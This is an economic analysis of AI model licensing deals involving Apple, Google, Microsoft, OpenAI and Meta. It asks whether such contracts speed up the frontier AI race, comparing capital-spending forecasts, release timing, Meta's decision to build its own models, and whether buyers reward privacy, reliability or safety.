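A lab may want a contract more for the users than for the money. Google pays Apple $20 billion a year for search placement, which suggests how much Apple's users can be worth to a supplier that shows them advertisements. If three labs competed for a prize of that size, they would spend another $13 billion a year, still under 2% of the four companies' capital spending. The Gemini licence gives Google much less of this value because Siri's users remain Apple's. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) suggests that Google might eventually get a share of purchases made through Siri, or have its Gemini app preinstalled on iPhones, though neither is among the known terms.

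In the deals whose data rules are known, the labs supplying the models gain little from the platforms' user data. Apple shares no user requests with Google, and Microsoft uses records from its own software to train its own models.

The boost to a lab's reputation could be worth more than the licence fee. Kahn and Nolan report that the Apple announcement lifted Google's stock market value above $4 trillion. If 0.1% of that value came from Apple's endorsement, the endorsement was worth $4 billion to shareholders, or four years of fees. Google hardly needs a higher share price to pay for research, but a lab that depends on investors does. At the $730 billion valuation OpenAI reached in February 2026, a 1% change is worth $7.3 billion. This could be the largest part of the calculation, but it is also the least certain, because nobody has measured how much a licence changes a lab's valuation.

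### Signs of a change of pace

If the Siri contract had made Google hurry, Google's spending plans might have grown faster than those of companies that were not competing for it. Fitzgerald's figures allow a rough comparison, in billions of dollars for 2026:

| | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
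| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Between January and July, Google raised its spending forecast by 11% at the midpoint of its range. Amazon and Meta each raised theirs by 10%, although neither was bidding to supply Siri. A cause common to all three companies explains the increases better than Apple's contract does. Amazon told investors that its customers wanted more capacity for both AI and ordinary computing, and it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

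This comparison can rule out only a large effect. Google's forecast range is $10 billion wide, about 15 times the extra spending that Apple's fee could produce in the contest model. Google could also have responded by moving chips and staff from other work to Gemini, which would not change its capital spending.

A larger prize also has less effect on companies that are already short of equipment or cash, because they may be unable to speed up even when they want to. Microsoft lowered its forecast in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and for Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter.

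#### Releases and memos

Release dates are no easier to interpret. In early December 2025, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising, The Wall Street Journal reported. The memo was more likely a response to Gemini 3, which Google had released two weeks earlier to very good reviews, than to the loss of a contract with Apple. Bloomberg had reported a month before the memo that Apple was close to choosing Google, but OpenAI says it had turned down the Apple work by choice. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days of the memo, too soon to have trained it in response, although the memo may have affected the release date.

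Even a real effect would be hard to see. Suppose a lab's last five major releases came two, five, three and four months apart. It then loses a contract and releases its next model three months after the previous one. It may have brought the release forward by a month, but three months is also well within its usual range. To learn more, outsiders would need to know the release date the lab had planned before it lost the contract.

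OpenAI's clearest response to Apple was in hardware. Altman told reporters in December 2025 that he saw Apple as OpenAI's main long-term rival, according to Kahn and Nolan. But OpenAI was planning devices before then.

The documents that connect a deal with research plans are mostly about platforms. Microsoft diverted computing capacity from its own AI teams to OpenAI, and announced a superintelligence team nine days after its contract allowed one. A document that the FTC obtained shows that executives at a cloud company decided against paying twice for generative AI after investing in a lab. These deals visibly changed how fast the platforms built models, but their effect on the labs is much harder to find.

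#### Other reasons to hurry

Labs had many other reasons to move fast in 2025 and 2026. Competitors released better models every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic were raising very large sums, and a strong release helps persuade investors. Cheaper computing let labs train more for the same money. Chinese developers gave away models that were only a few months behind, which made older American models hard to sell at a premium.

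These pressures also rose and fell together with the deals. A lab with a strong new model attracts investors, customers and platforms in the same quarter, so a contract may follow faster releases instead of causing them. Amazon's investments also supplied computing capacity, so if Anthropic sped up after April 2026, it may have done so simply because it finally had enough chips.

### Meta, the giant that chose to build

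Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best comparison for Apple. It has an enormous number of users and could have licensed a model, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors he was focused on making Meta "the leading frontier AI lab" (Meta, 2025).

Meta had depended on another company's platform for years. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, and Meta later said this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, according to Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*. That one-year loss is ten times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. This experience gave Meta reason to pay a lot for independence, even if a licence is cheaper. Zuckerberg also told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta's products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding images and video. Apple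 met a similar need with a custom version of a licensed model, so this need alone would not have required Meta to build its own.

#### What it spent, and how it went

Meta plans about twice as much capital spending in 2026 as in 2025, when it spent $72 billion. Zuckerberg said he approved a commitment of $100 billion to $200 billion before seeing the models it would pay for. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) quotes Meta's finance chief warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". By the third quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

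The first results were disappointing. In March 2026 Meta postponed a model code-named Avocado to at least May. In internal tests, Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. The New York Times reported that the leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's products but had not decided. Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters had their own source for Avocado's performance but relied on the Times for the discussion of a licence. Meta told Reuters about its models' progress but did not address a licence.

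The story is plausible because Meta was already a Gemini customer. It used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams because it had found Gemini better than its own Llama models. It then began moving this work to Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. In October it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model. Meta used a rival's model while it built a replacement, much as Microsoft did, and a licence for its main products might have served the same purpose.

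#### What a builder adds to the race

A builder competes for researchers as well as chips. Pay for AI staff was the second-biggest cause of Meta's expected cost growth in 2026, after computing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses, though a Meta executive told staff that only a few senior people had received such offers. That month OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told employees that the company was "recalibrating comp", Wired reported. His statement is more direct evidence of a lab responding to a rival than anything that followed the Siri contract. Meta also hired the head of Apple's foundation models team, which can only have made Apple more dependent on a licence.

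Meta also now sells developers access to Muse Wonder, and in November 2026 it released a small model, Muse Ember. Meta says in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. The scores come from an outside testing company, but Ember's costs are estimates. A company that licenses a model instead of building one doesn't put this pressure on other labs' prices.

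But a platform that builds its own model also removes its users from the market other labs compete for. About 3.5 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and a lab that wants to supply their assistant now has to beat Meta's own model first. If Meta had licensed a model instead, other labs could have competed for the contract to serve those users.

The break-even ratio gives an idea of which effect is larger. Suppose Meta and three equal rivals each put $14 billion a year, a tenth of Meta's capital spending, into the race. A licence would then have to be worth more than $9.3 billion a year to offset Meta's withdrawal. Apple pays about 67 cents per iPhone user, and at that rate a licence for Meta's 3.5 billion users would bring in $2.3 billion a year, a quarter of that amount. By this estimate, Meta's withdrawal would have eased the race unless the licence was worth another $7 billion a year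 in users, data and reputation. Apple had far less spending to withdraw, so the same kind of licence can intensify the race in its case.

Meta's data centres complicate this estimate. Zuckerberg says a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, plus about $15 billion a year to run. Meta plans to start selling computing capacity to others. If it stopped training frontier models and rented the same data centres to OpenAI or Anthropic, the race would have one fewer lab but the same total computing capacity.

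### Whether buyers reward care

Buyers reward capability. Suleyman told Semafor that real-world adoption closely follows benchmark performance, at least for the top labs. There are fewer documented cases of privacy, reliability or safety deciding which lab a buyer chose.

Apple's privacy conditions affected where Gemini runs and what Google learns from it, but probably not which lab Apple chose. The theory that Google could offer better guarantees came from Hamza Mudassir, a Cambridge business lecturer whom Kahn and Nolan interviewed, not from Apple.

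A privacy rule limited Anthropic's sales through Microsoft. When Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most Copilot business customers in January 2026, it left Claude off by default in the European Union and Britain. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, Anthropic's models were outside Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. A different hosting arrangement could have lifted this limit, but a slightly better model would not have.

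Reliable supply has mattered too. Meta was already replacing Gemini when Google limited how much Meta could use it, and the shortage gave Meta another reason to continue. The need for reliable supply does not necessarily slow the race, because a lab that wants to look dependable has to buy more computing capacity, and it can use some of that capacity for training.

The evidence is weakest on safety. Apple told a court that it vets chatbots for safety, but it was defending itself against a company it had not chosen. The risks it listed were mostly harms to individual users, including children, so a lab could satisfy Apple with better content filters and still cut short its tests for more dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

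The larger a contract is, the more reason a lab has to spend money on meeting its safety condition. Suppose three labs' models are worth 10, 9 and 8 to a platform, which rejects any model that fails more than 2% of its safety tests. If the best model fails 5%, the platform takes the second. If the leading lab fixed the problem, it would win the contract and could charge 1, its lead over the runner-up. If the fix costs 3, the lab would lose money with one such customer but profit with four. Once its model meets the 2% limit, the lab gains nothing more from this rule by making the model safer.

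A platform could instead count safety in its ranking, so that each safety improvement makes a model more likely to be chosen. Microsoft is well placed to do this because it compares models continually and can move work between them within weeks. Apple would have the most influence before signing or renewing a contract, when a lab could still lose the deal by failing the test.
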